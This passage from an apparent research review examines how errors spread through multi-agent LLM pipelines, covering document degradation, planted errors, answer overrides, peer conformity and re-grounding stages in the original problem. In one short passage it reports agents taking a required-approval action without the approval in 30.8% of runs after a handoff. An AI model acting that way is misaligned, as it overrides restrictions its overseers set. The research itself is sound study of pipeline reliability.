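| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three, which were frontier models in spring 2026, lost 25% on average, and all 19 models together lost about half. The 25% is the average loss by the end of 20 edits, so IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* was wrong to report that the best systems corrupted data about a quarter of the time. The scoring gives more weight to what matters in each kind of document, so a 25% loss doesn't mean a quarter of the words. In a recipe, for instance, the ingredients count for 40% of the score.

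About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, single round trips that lost at least 10 points. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had had at least one such drop, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's and 96% of GPT 4o's. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder to catch, since counting the entries would reveal a deletion but not a changed amount.

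In one sense, nearly all of this loss is inherited. If the third edit deletes an entry from the accounts, the entry is still missing after the twentieth, because no later session can restore it. Old damage could also cause new mistakes, but the averages give no sign that this effect is large. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip and only 0.6 in its last. But the losses could also have slowed because later trips repeat the same edits and a badly damaged document has less left to lose. The score doesn't distinguish errors made in an edit from errors made in its reversal.

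The amount of text also matters. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files from the context raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Some of the damage that accumulates over 20 edits therefore comes from the difficulty of reading and rewriting long files, which would cause errors even if the model's input were perfect.

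The paper drew enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not as a measure of task success or a model's overall ability. Working products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. The paper tested a simple set of tools for reading and writing files and running code, and GPT 5.4 scored slightly lower with them, at 68.3. Microsoft cautions that this basic setup does not represent systems that engineers have tuned for a particular job.

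The results also varied widely by field. For Python code, the strong models lost less than 1% on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the score in only 11 of the 52 fields. Newer models did much better overall. The final score rose from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer. That gain came from capability alone, but the stronger model made every edit. The result therefore shows that better models damage documents less, but not whether a better model could repair a document that a worse one had already damaged.

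### Planting an error and following it

In all these experiments the models made their own mistakes, so there were fewest to study from the strongest models. Planting errors avoids this problem. *From Local Errors to System Failures* ran each question through a system of agents twice, once unchanged and once with an inserted error, such as a wrong date, and kept everything else the same. Most of the questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The paper tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six arrangements that included a sequential chain, voting and debate.

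Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and by 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, had the highest accuracy on unchanged questions in every arrangement, but lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

This looks like strong support for the claim that a stronger model does not fix inherited errors, but it needs two qualifications. First, a model that answers more questions correctly has more accuracy to lose. Second, an error in the shared input may remove facts needed for the correct answer. No agent could then derive that answer, just as no model could derive the hidden numbers in the tool-calling test.

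The small effect of an error at one agent may not carry over to a strict chain. The other agents still had the correct text, and in a vote or a debate they can outweigh the one that was misled, but a strict chain has no agents in that position. The arrangement of the agents also mattered a lot, even with the same model. With errors in the shared input, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop.

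The researchers also use measurements from the paired runs in their predictive model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). Suppose an error changes the first agent's message by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 80% of that change reaches the second agent's input, the input changes by 0.4, and if the agent passes on half of that, its output changes by 0.2. If the same percentages apply to a third agent, its output changes by 0.08. The full model makes this calculation for four kinds of error at once and adds up the effects along every route from the error to the final answer.

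REPA was good at predicting where errors would do the most damage. For the three models, the correlation between its ranking of conditions and the measured ranking was 0.83 to 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that skips the individual agents. REPA predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than the simpler method, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' own set of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and question sets, the ranking correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

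A good ranking is enough for some purposes. When the researchers disabled one agent on purpose, a related method located it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. Using REPA to choose one agent to receive relevant documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over a system with no retrieved documents and used 16% more tokens. However, REPA predicts changes in the content of messages, as judged by another language model, and a large change does not always make the final answer wrong.

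### What remains mixed together

The five experiments make different comparisons, so each isolates a different part of the problem:

| Experiment | What it compares | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Invocation-Level Reliability* | The same task with a correct history and with the model's own | Inherited errors, apart from the effect of longer context | How strong models handle wrong inputs, since they made so few errors |
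| Wan and colleagues | Single tasks and chains of them | The gap between real chains and the product rule | Repair, lenient grading and clustered successes |
| Siu and colleagues | The same chain with instructions together or in turn | The effect of how the work is presented | Task difficulty, long sessions and inherited errors |
| Laban and colleagues | A document before and after repeated edits | Total damage, and the effects of document size and irrelevant files | Old damage carried forward and new mistakes that it causes |
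| *From Local Errors to System Failures* | The same question with and without a planted error | The effect of a known error on a system | How often such errors arise in ordinary use |

Only the tool-calling experiment estimates how much of the loss is inherited when models make their own mistakes. In six-call tasks, the inherited loss was about two thirds of clean-context accuracy for two small models and very roughly a fifth for Llama 3.3 70B. None of these experiments provides a comparable figure for a frontier model.

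With a modest change, DELEGATE-52 could test whether old errors cause new ones. Before each round trip, the experimenter would give the model either the undamaged original or the document as earlier sessions had left it, and count only the new damage. If the model made more new mistakes on the damaged version, the old errors would be causing them. A further version could give a strong model a document that a weak model had damaged, which would directly test whether a more capable model later in the chain makes up for earlier mistakes.

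## Why does a capable agent follow a wrong message, or fail to repair it?

Reading an upstream message seems harmless if the agent can also see the source. If the payment agent in the contract example could read both the contract and the discount agent's figure, it could use the figure when it helped and ignore it otherwise.

Decision theory supports this expectation. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, uses a definition under which signal A is more informative than signal B if a decision-maker can achieve with A anything achievable with B. One way to show this is to produce B from A without further information, a test that QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* credits to Blackwell. An agent with both evidence and a message can ignore the message and use the evidence alone, so the pair is at least as informative as the evidence.

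In symbols, let e be the evidence, m the message and a a possible answer. The best achievable accuracy is

- with the evidence alone: the average over e of maxₐ P(a is right | e)
- with both: the average over e and m of maxₐ P(a is right | e, m).

Adding m never lowers the best achievable accuracy, because the receiver can always give the answer it would have chosen from e alone. Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, from the 1960s, likewise implies that a signal cannot have negative value if its recipient is free to ignore it.

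This guarantee applies to average accuracy, not to each question. Suppose a receiver would get 70 of 100 questions right alone, and the upstream agent is right 90% of the time, independently of the receiver. If the receiver always follows the message, it gets 90 right but loses 7 of the 70 it would have gotten right alone. Each of those 7 is an *override*, a case in which a stage would have answered correctly alone but answers wrongly after reading the upstream message. So even a very useful message causes some overrides. The theory fails in practice only if messages make receivers less accurate on average.

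### A message the receiver could have ignored

Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested this on single handoffs in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026). An upstream agent, usually GPT-4o mini, answered a question and passed on its reasoning and answer. A downstream agent then answered the same question using evidence, such as the relevant articles or a database description, and either the upstream message or a placeholder. The five downstream models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus.

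The receiver had complete evidence as well as the message, so this was not a strict chain. To find the items a receiver could solve alone, the researchers ran each one three times without the message and kept those the receiver got right at least twice. Across five benchmarks, the receivers could solve 2,667 items without the message. The message overrode the correct answer on 297 of them, or 11.1%. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries.

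Messages also corrected many wrong answers. This table adds up the results of all five receivers on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Upstream answers that were wrong | Right alone, wrong with the message | Wrong alone, right with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 61% | 93 of 386 (24%) | 45 of 364 (12%) |
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 50% | 83 of 859 (10%) | 24 of 141 (17%) |
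| LBMusique (the same kind of question) | 44% | 69 of 503 (14%) | 71 of 297 (24%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (the same kind of question) | 13% | 29 of 436 (7%) | 62 of 164 (38%) |

Overall, messages fixed 21% of the receivers' wrong answers and spoiled 13% of their right ones. But the receivers were right more often than wrong, so the messages spoiled 274 answers and fixed only 202. On the fifth benchmark, the reading test DROP, messages spoiled 23 of 483 right answers and raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

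When the upstream answer was right, reading it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 90% on LBMusique and from 54% to 83% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, right messages raised its accuracy by 5 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 20.

On the four benchmarks in the table, the message significantly lowered average accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark and raised it in four. Six of the 13 losses remain significant after a strict correction for running 20 tests. Gong and colleagues put the overall average effect at −0.6 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. When they removed the evidence, the same messages raised accuracy in all 20 combinations, by 11 to 47 points.

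The messages made some receivers worse on average, which could not happen to a receiver that used them ideally. Ideal use requires knowing how reliable each message is, but the real receivers had no reliability figures. On HotpotQA, receivers that were right 86% of the time alone sometimes deferred to an agent that was right half the time. On BIRD, the prompt even included a warning that the draft might be wrong.

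Overrides account for only part of inherited error. GPT-4o mini copied 93% of the wrong upstream answers on BIRD, but in most of those cases it could not have solved the problem anyway. This is unsurprising, since the same model wrote the upstream messages.

### What the receiver copies

Gong and colleagues checked 82 overrides and found that in 77 of them (94%) the receiver gave the upstream agent's exact wrong answer or a close match. If the messages had merely confused the receivers, their new wrong answers would have varied.

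They also had another model rewrite each message to argue for the opposite conclusion. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when the rewrite made a right conclusion wrong and rose when it made a wrong conclusion right. On 2WikiMultihopQA, changing right messages to wrong ones cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 83% to 11%, far below the 54% it achieved with no message.

The rewriting also changed much of the reasoning. In a narrower test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence of a correct message. On LBMusique, GPT-4o mini abandoned 12 of 48 right answers, DeepSeek V3.2 abandoned 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 abandoned 3 of 49. On BIRD, no receiver abandoned more than one right answer. A wrong conclusion can therefore be enough to mislead some models on some tasks, but changing the reasoning too adds to the effect.

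The paper prints six examples of a receiver's reasoning, and in at least three the answer scored as wrong is defensible. One question asks in which larger area Tenerife is the most populated island. The expected answer is Macaronesia. The upstream agent answered the Canary Islands, and the evidence also describes Tenerife as the most populated of those. In such cases the receiver may have used the message to decide how to read an ambiguous question. Six examples are too few to estimate how common this is.

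### Which explanations the controls rule out

A receiver might follow a message out of deference to a teammate. To test this, Gong and colleagues showed the same wrong messages under different labels. They used HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer alone, and counted how many it then got wrong:

| How the prompt presents the message | GPT-4o mini (64 questions) | DeepSeek V3.2 (64) | Kimi K2.6 (70) |
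|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A teammate's draft | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| An unverified tool's draft | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source named | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| A teammate's draft, with a note that the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

No difference between the four labels was significant. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2, most comparisons were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points, but Kimi K2.6 made too few errors for a firm conclusion. Deference to a teammate therefore doesn't explain the overrides, and labeling a message "unverified" did not protect the receiver.

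Labels that signal rank may make a model more likely to abandon a right answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated peers who disagreed with each other. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when no peer had a title, and 20.6% when one peer had a title such as "team leader".

Gong and colleagues found that wrong messages did just as much damage when receivers answered from the evidence before reading them. The damage is therefore not caused by receivers reading the message before forming a view.

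A second attempt could also change answers at random, whatever the message contains, so the researchers gave both groups the same two-step review but replaced the message with a placeholder in one group. On HotpotQA questions with a wrong upstream answer, GPT-4o mini answered 34 correctly with the placeholder but incorrectly with the message, and 5 the other way round. For DeepSeek V3.2, the counts were 9 and 0. The harm therefore came from the content of the message rather than the extra review.

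A small part of the effect comes from how answers are scored. A receiver may change the form of a right answer, and the scoring software then marks it wrong. Extracting just the "yes" or "no" from longer answers lowered the override rate on some benchmarks but did not eliminate it.

Finally, a receiver might not reason enough about the message. Gong and colleagues told four models to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). On HotpotQA, the override rate barely changed for three of them and rose from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4, though none of the changes was significant. On LBMusique, Kimi K2.6's rate fell from 91% to 45% on the 11 questions that allow a direct comparison. Reasoning was much more effective against errors that the researchers had injected. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek V3.2's override rate for injected errors from 45% to 9%. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to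 reject because they come with the argument that led the upstream agent to them.

When they dropped their own answer for the one in a message, GPT-4o mini wrote no real reasoning in 76% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 87%, despite the instruction, so this barely tested their reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 wrote out their reasoning, and in nearly all of 60 cases they cited the relevant evidence but still gave the upstream agent's answer. In one case, DeepSeek wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" a film director, then chose the same director "for consistency".

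### Why not just reject the bad messages?

A receiver that rejects every message loses the good ones too. On BIRD, removing the message raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 10.9 points where the upstream answer was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 points where it was right. Suppose a detector flags suspicious messages and the system removes only those. Let the detector's *precision*, q, be the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removal pays if

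q × 10.9 > (1 − q) × 20.7,

which requires a precision of about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA the gain is only 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, so the detector would need a precision of 94%.

Gong and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector, giving it both the message and the evidence. On BIRD, its precision was 92%, and accuracy rose from 40% to 46%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where few upstream answers were wrong, its precision was only 35%, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. The samples were small, but both changes were in the direction expected from the break-even figures.

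A wrong message may still contain useful information. On LBMusique questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong as the upstream agent, its messages raised the receiver's average accuracy by 10.5 points. They lowered accuracy on questions the receiver could solve alone but helped on others, usually because the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right. To block only harmful changes without a separate detector, the receiving model would therefore have to identify when its original answer was right.

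Hu measured this self-knowledge in six families of open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, saw how a panel of peers had answered, and answered again. Hu scored signals of self-knowledge by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best signals, such as the model's confidence or its internal activity, scored between 0.64 and 0.89. In the Qwen2.5 family, self-knowledge stopped improving at about 7 billion parameters, though Hu tested models up to 72 billion. A filter based on confidence could stop about 95% of the harmful changes of answer only by also blocking most of the helpful ones.

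Prompts that tell a model to stand firm have the same drawback. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. One wrong peer made the models give up 11% of their right answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 43% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up 23% and 71%.

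The best published prompt for resisting peers helped the models keep 7.9 points more of their right MMLU answers when the peers were wrong, but it also made them accept 15.3 points fewer of the corrections when the peers were right. Five different prompts all produced this kind of tradeoff.

Step-by-step reasoning avoided the trade-off between keeping right answers and accepting corrections in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer for itself. Models kept more of their right answers (by 7.2 points) and also accepted more corrections (by 9.6 points). In subjects that depend on recall, it made no significant difference to either. The benefit depends on *re-derivability*, which is how much of what a stage needs it can rebuild from the source without trusting the upstream message. For example, an agent that can recalculate a discount has a reason to reject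 a wrong one, which it wouldn't have if it could only compare its memory with someone else's claim.

It is unclear whether models are generally easier to mislead than to correct. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models gave up 16% of their right answers when the group was divided and 63% when six peers agreed on a wrong answer. They fixed 33% of their wrong answers when the group was divided and only 52% when six peers agreed on the right answer. The models varied widely, with Qwen2.5-7B giving up 96% of its right answers to wrong peers and Gemma-2-9B giving up 18%. But in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, which tested more models, peers with the right answer led models to fix 60% of their wrong MMLU answers, while peers with a wrong answer led them to give up only 23% of their right ones.

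These peer experiments differ from a chain because most of the simulated peers gave only an answer, and the models had no source to check it against. The results therefore can't show how well a receiver would do if it had the original document.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

Suppose the payment agent can read the contract and receives the wrong figure. It could fail in three ways:

- It does not notice that the $2,400 behind the figure conflicts with the $4,200 in the contract.
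- It notices the conflict but pays $2,160 anyway.
- It rejects the figure, starts again from $4,200, deducts 20% by mistake and pays $3,360.

If the agent pays $2,160, the payment alone does not show whether it noticed the conflict, and its written reasoning is only a partial guide. The people who classified the 60 reasoning texts for Gong and colleagues agreed that the models had used the evidence, but could not reliably distinguish cases where a model noticed the conflict from cases where it found an excuse for the upstream answer.

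Researchers have therefore looked inside the models. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to tell these problems from unaltered ones.

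The probe did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. But in standard mode, none of the 258 answers from each model contained any expression of doubt. The probe also could not predict which contaminated problems would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53.

The probe's success suggests that the models notice errors without acting on them, but it doesn't establish this. Some of the signal is in the text itself, since a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's input layer, averaged over the whole prompt, scored about 0.91 before the model had done any computation. The probe also recognised kinds of error missing from its training, with scores above 0.91, so it had learned more than a few specific patterns. But as Goel and colleagues say, finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it. The models also got only 23% to 31% of final answers right on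 clean problems, and a model that can't do the arithmetic will often fail whether or not it notices the error.

In one comparison, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on contaminated problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2% when the researchers switched on its thinking mode, while the probe worked as well as before. However, its outputs averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for thinking mode, so the software may have cut the model off before it reached an answer.

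Other evidence for the gap is mixed. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the internal activity of agents moving through simple grid worlds often represented the situation more reliably than their moves reflected it. By contrast, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the apparent hidden knowledge is already visible in the model's output, in how strongly the model favours one verdict over another. The model mainly sets the threshold between the verdicts in the wrong place, which a developer can correct without examining internal activity. Using internal activity improved the AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.076 over using the strength of that preference.

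### Revising an answer and getting it wrong

Goel and colleagues also used their probe as an alarm. When it went off during one of 65 contaminated problems, they tried one of three interventions on Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model to check its work changed no outcomes. Having it redo the previous step fixed 21 wrong final answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Generating several continuations and choosing the one the probe rated least suspicious fixed 4 wrong answers and made 1 right answer wrong. Redoing the step removed the contaminated input, but a weak model can easily make a new error when it works out a replacement.

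Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured revision more broadly. They sort a downstream agent's response into four types:

| Response | Upstream answer | What the downstream agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Right | Keeps it |
| Inherit-propagate | Wrong | Keeps it |
| Detect-correct | Wrong | Changes it to the right answer |
| Detect-miscorrect | Wrong | Changes it to another wrong answer |

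The experiments used five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 1B. In one procedure, three copies of a model debated mathematics or science questions over five rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and procedure, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

The researchers count any changed answer as a "detection," which is misleading. A model may have changed its answer because it noticed an error, but it may also have made a mistake while recalculating or written the same number in a different format. The researchers also switched off Gemini's extended reasoning, and the GPT-4.1 models have none, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer. Debate and self-review are not chains, because every agent still sees the original question.

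Accuracy can rise even when most revised answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. In debates on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.4 points on the science test GPQA Diamond. Most debates changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way, though Llama 3.2 1B lost 9 points on school-level mathematics. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting produced much of the gain on the hardest questions.

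Changes lower accuracy when they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports that these were less than 2% of all changes, but its own results contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its GPQA answers, it made 126 changes, of which about 43 ended in the right answer. Its accuracy still fell by 2 points, so it must have lost more than 43 right answers. Unreadable outputs may account for some of those losses, but far too few to bring the share of right-to-wrong changes down to 2%. In that test, much of the damage probably came from changing answers that were already right.

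The questions whose answers need repair are also the hard ones, so a model that has failed one is likely to fail it again, whether it revises its answer or starts afresh. Nilayam and colleagues did not compare revisions with fresh attempts at the same questions, so they can't show that models are worse at revising than at starting afresh.

An agent can revise better when it is told specifically what is wrong. Gong and colleagues added different notes to wrong messages and let the receiver try again. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little. A note that correctly identified which claim conflicted with which evidence helped most, with significant gains on both BIRD and LBMusique. A note that pointed to a made-up conflict did not help. The researchers could write the correct notes only because they already knew the right answers. In a working chain, some stage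 would have to find the conflict by comparing the message with the source.

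## What is lost when a stage cannot see the source?

In a strict chain, no stage after the first can check a message against the source. To measure the effect of this restriction, an experimenter can run the chain twice with the same model, stages and instructions, changing only whether the later stages see the original problem. Comparing a chain with a single call does not isolate this effect, because the two also differ in their prompts and number of calls.

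Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran this experiment on 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They used 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). In their main chain, the first of four stages lists the numbers in the problem and what must be found, a later one sets up the calculation, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. They compared a strict chain, in which only the first stage saw the original problem, with a version in which every later stage saw it too, which is called *re-grounding*. They inserted no errors. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

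In the main chain, 17 models out of 20 had a clearly positive tax on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. These are the MATH-500 results for the model with the largest tax, Gemma 3 12B, and for the three newest models:

| Model | Strict chain | Re-grounded chain | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
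| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Re-grounding closed 63% of the gap between Gemma 3's strict chain and its single call. The median was also 63% across all cases where the single call beat the strict chain by more than 5 points.

In a rough comparison using the two Gemma models, access to the problem raised accuracy more than upgrading the model did. Moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 raised accuracy in the strict chain by 30 points, while re-grounding Gemma 3 in the problem raised it by 40.5. This is only one pair of models, and the same model ran every stage, so the comparison can't show what upgrading just a later stage would do.

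A re-grounded stage also has more text to read, and the extra text alone might change its answers. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave later stages a copy of the problem with at most one word left visible. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on the three models tested. So the benefit of re-grounding came from the content of the problem. The test covered only GSM-Hard, however, and the researchers never let the strict chain use the same number of extra tokens for more reasoning.

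Showing only part of the problem did not help much either. Showing half of its words recovered almost none of the loss, and three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%.

### What the messages leave out

A message can contain no false statements and still make the next stage fail. Suppose a problem says that a shop sold 12 apples and three times as many pears, and asks how many pieces of fruit it sold. A stage told to list the numbers and the question might write "12 apples; 3; how many pieces of fruit?" Everything in that message comes from the problem, but the next stage can't tell that the shop sold 36 pears.

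Bu and colleagues tested the effect of such omissions by rewriting one stage's instruction in a three-stage chain. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's tax on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| What the stage must pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus every relationship between the numbers | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the stage wrote a list, telling it to keep relationships lowered the tax for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. Gemma 3 was an extreme case. Averaged over the nine models, keeping relationships lowered the tax by 6.3 points and writing prose lowered it by 5.2. The tax is the gap between the strict and re-grounded chains, so a lower tax does not by itself prove that the strict chain improved.

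Some of the tax came from an instruction that didn't suit the problems, since a list of numbers is a bad summary of many algebra and geometry questions. When the researchers reworded the three-stage chain without mathematical vocabulary, the tax of its list-writing version fell by 11.5 to 35 points on all seven models that had shown a tax. But poor wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same change to a four-stage chain left the tax in place on four of five models, and Gemma 3's rose from 35.5 to 45 points.

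The tax may also be smaller outside mathematics. On LastLetter, a simple word task, it ranged from −5 to 7.5 points in four comparisons covering two models. For the same models and chains on MATH-500, it ranged from 15.5 to 27 points.

Omissions can have worse consequences than a wrong sum. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a binding restriction, such as a required approval, stays binding after a handoff between agents. In one condition, a summary left an unresolved approval for the next role to deal with. The restriction stopped being binding in 34.2% of 120 runs, and an agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%. Neither happened in the matched control runs.

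### Which stage should see the problem again?

Bu and colleagues found that if a builder can re-ground only one stage, an early one can be the wrong choice, even though everything after it depends on its output. In one of their chains, the first stage restated the problem in full, the second cut it down to a list, and the third solved it, so information was lost in the handoff between the second and third stages.

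On MATH-500, re-grounding only the third stage raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as re-grounding every later stage (25 points). Re-grounding only the second stage lowered accuracy for all seven models tested, by 0.5 to 7 points (2.5 for Gemma 3 12B). On both benchmarks, re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models.

The second stage already had a full restatement, so seeing the original problem added little, and its instructions still made it write a short list. Something similar could happen with the supplier payments. Suppose the contract grants the 10% discount only if the company pays within 30 days, and a summarising agent passes on only the amounts. Showing that agent the contract again won't help the discount agent, which never receives the condition it needs. This explains why re-grounding before the loss doesn't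 help, but not why it did slight harm.

The third stage also did most of the problem-solving, so seeing the original problem might have helped it wherever the loss occurred. A second chain, in which the lossy handoff came first, helps rule this out. Re-grounding the second stage of that chain helped all seven models on MATH-500, even though a different stage solved the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the second stage reads a different kind of message in each chain.

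The researchers also tried to predict which stages would suffer most. They expected a stage that may output only a formula to suffer, and a stage that may reason step by step to cope, because it could work out what was missing. They fixed this prediction in writing before running two new chains. One of the chains had two handoffs with the same instruction for the sender but different instructions for the receiver. The table shows how many points each receiver gained on GSM-Hard when it alone saw the problem again:

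| Model | Receiver that outputs only a formula | Receiver that reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The result was the opposite of the prediction for every model. Freedom to reason did not make up for being unable to see the original problem, which fits the information limit described earlier. However, the stage that could reason was also the one that solved the problem, so it may have gained more from seeing it because it needed more facts. Without a reliable rule, a builder has to find the damaging handoff by giving the original problem back to one stage at a time and measuring the change.

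### When the first message is wrong

The decomposition tax combines the effects of omissions and of any mistakes the models make. A companion paper by the same group, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), isolated a single known error. The researchers inserted a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first stage's message in a four-stage chain, then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They used 120 GSM-Hard problems and four models, with extended reasoning switched off.

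The main measure is *retention*, the chain's accuracy with the error divided by its accuracy without it. Qwen3-14B's strict chain solved 56.7% of the problems without the error and 20.8% with it, a retention of 0.368. When all the later stages saw the problem, the model's chain solved 86.7% without the error and 60% with it, a retention of 0.692.

| Model | Strict chain, without → with the error | Re-grounded chain, without → with the error | Retention, strict → re-grounded |
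|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% → 20.8% | 86.7% → 60.0% | 0.368 → 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 57.5% | 0.289 → 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% → 19.2% | 82.5% → 58.3% | 0.230 → 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 13.3% | 38.3% → 36.7% | 0.667 → 0.957 |

Blanking out the words of the problem removed the benefit of re-grounding. Qwen3-14B solved 37.5% of the problems with half the words visible, but only 19.2% with every word blank, about the same as with no re-grounding. Phi-4 scored far worse with the fully blanked problem than with the real one, although the blanked version made the prompt slightly longer.

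Re-grounding raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.2 points when the first message was wrong and by 30 points when it was right, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the apparent recovery was the chain regaining information that it loses even when the first message is right. Phi-4 gives much clearer evidence of repair, because re-grounding added 39.2 points when the message was wrong and did nothing for its error-free chain.

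Most of the gain came from showing the problem to one stage, the one that received the wrong message. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the error from 20.8% to 53.3% and used about 60 extra tokens per problem, in a chain that already used about 918. Showing the problem to a second stage as well raised accuracy to 60%, and adding a third made no further difference.

Even when they could see the problem, the two Qwen models and Phi-4 missed about 30% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.2% when the researchers replaced the wrong message with a single uninformative line, so it was apparently following a message it could have overruled, as in the overrides described earlier. The same replacement did not significantly change the Qwen models' accuracy.

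The benefit of seeing the source also depended heavily on the task. On logic puzzles, re-grounding raised Phi-4's accuracy from 30% to 92.5% when the error was present. On a grid-navigation task that Phi-4 solved perfectly without the error, its accuracy with the error was 3.3% in the strict chain and 5.8% when every later stage could see the problem. The title of the re-derivability paper is therefore too strong, because a model can have everything it needs to reject an error and still fail to do so.

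### Passing on the conversation, or adding an inspector

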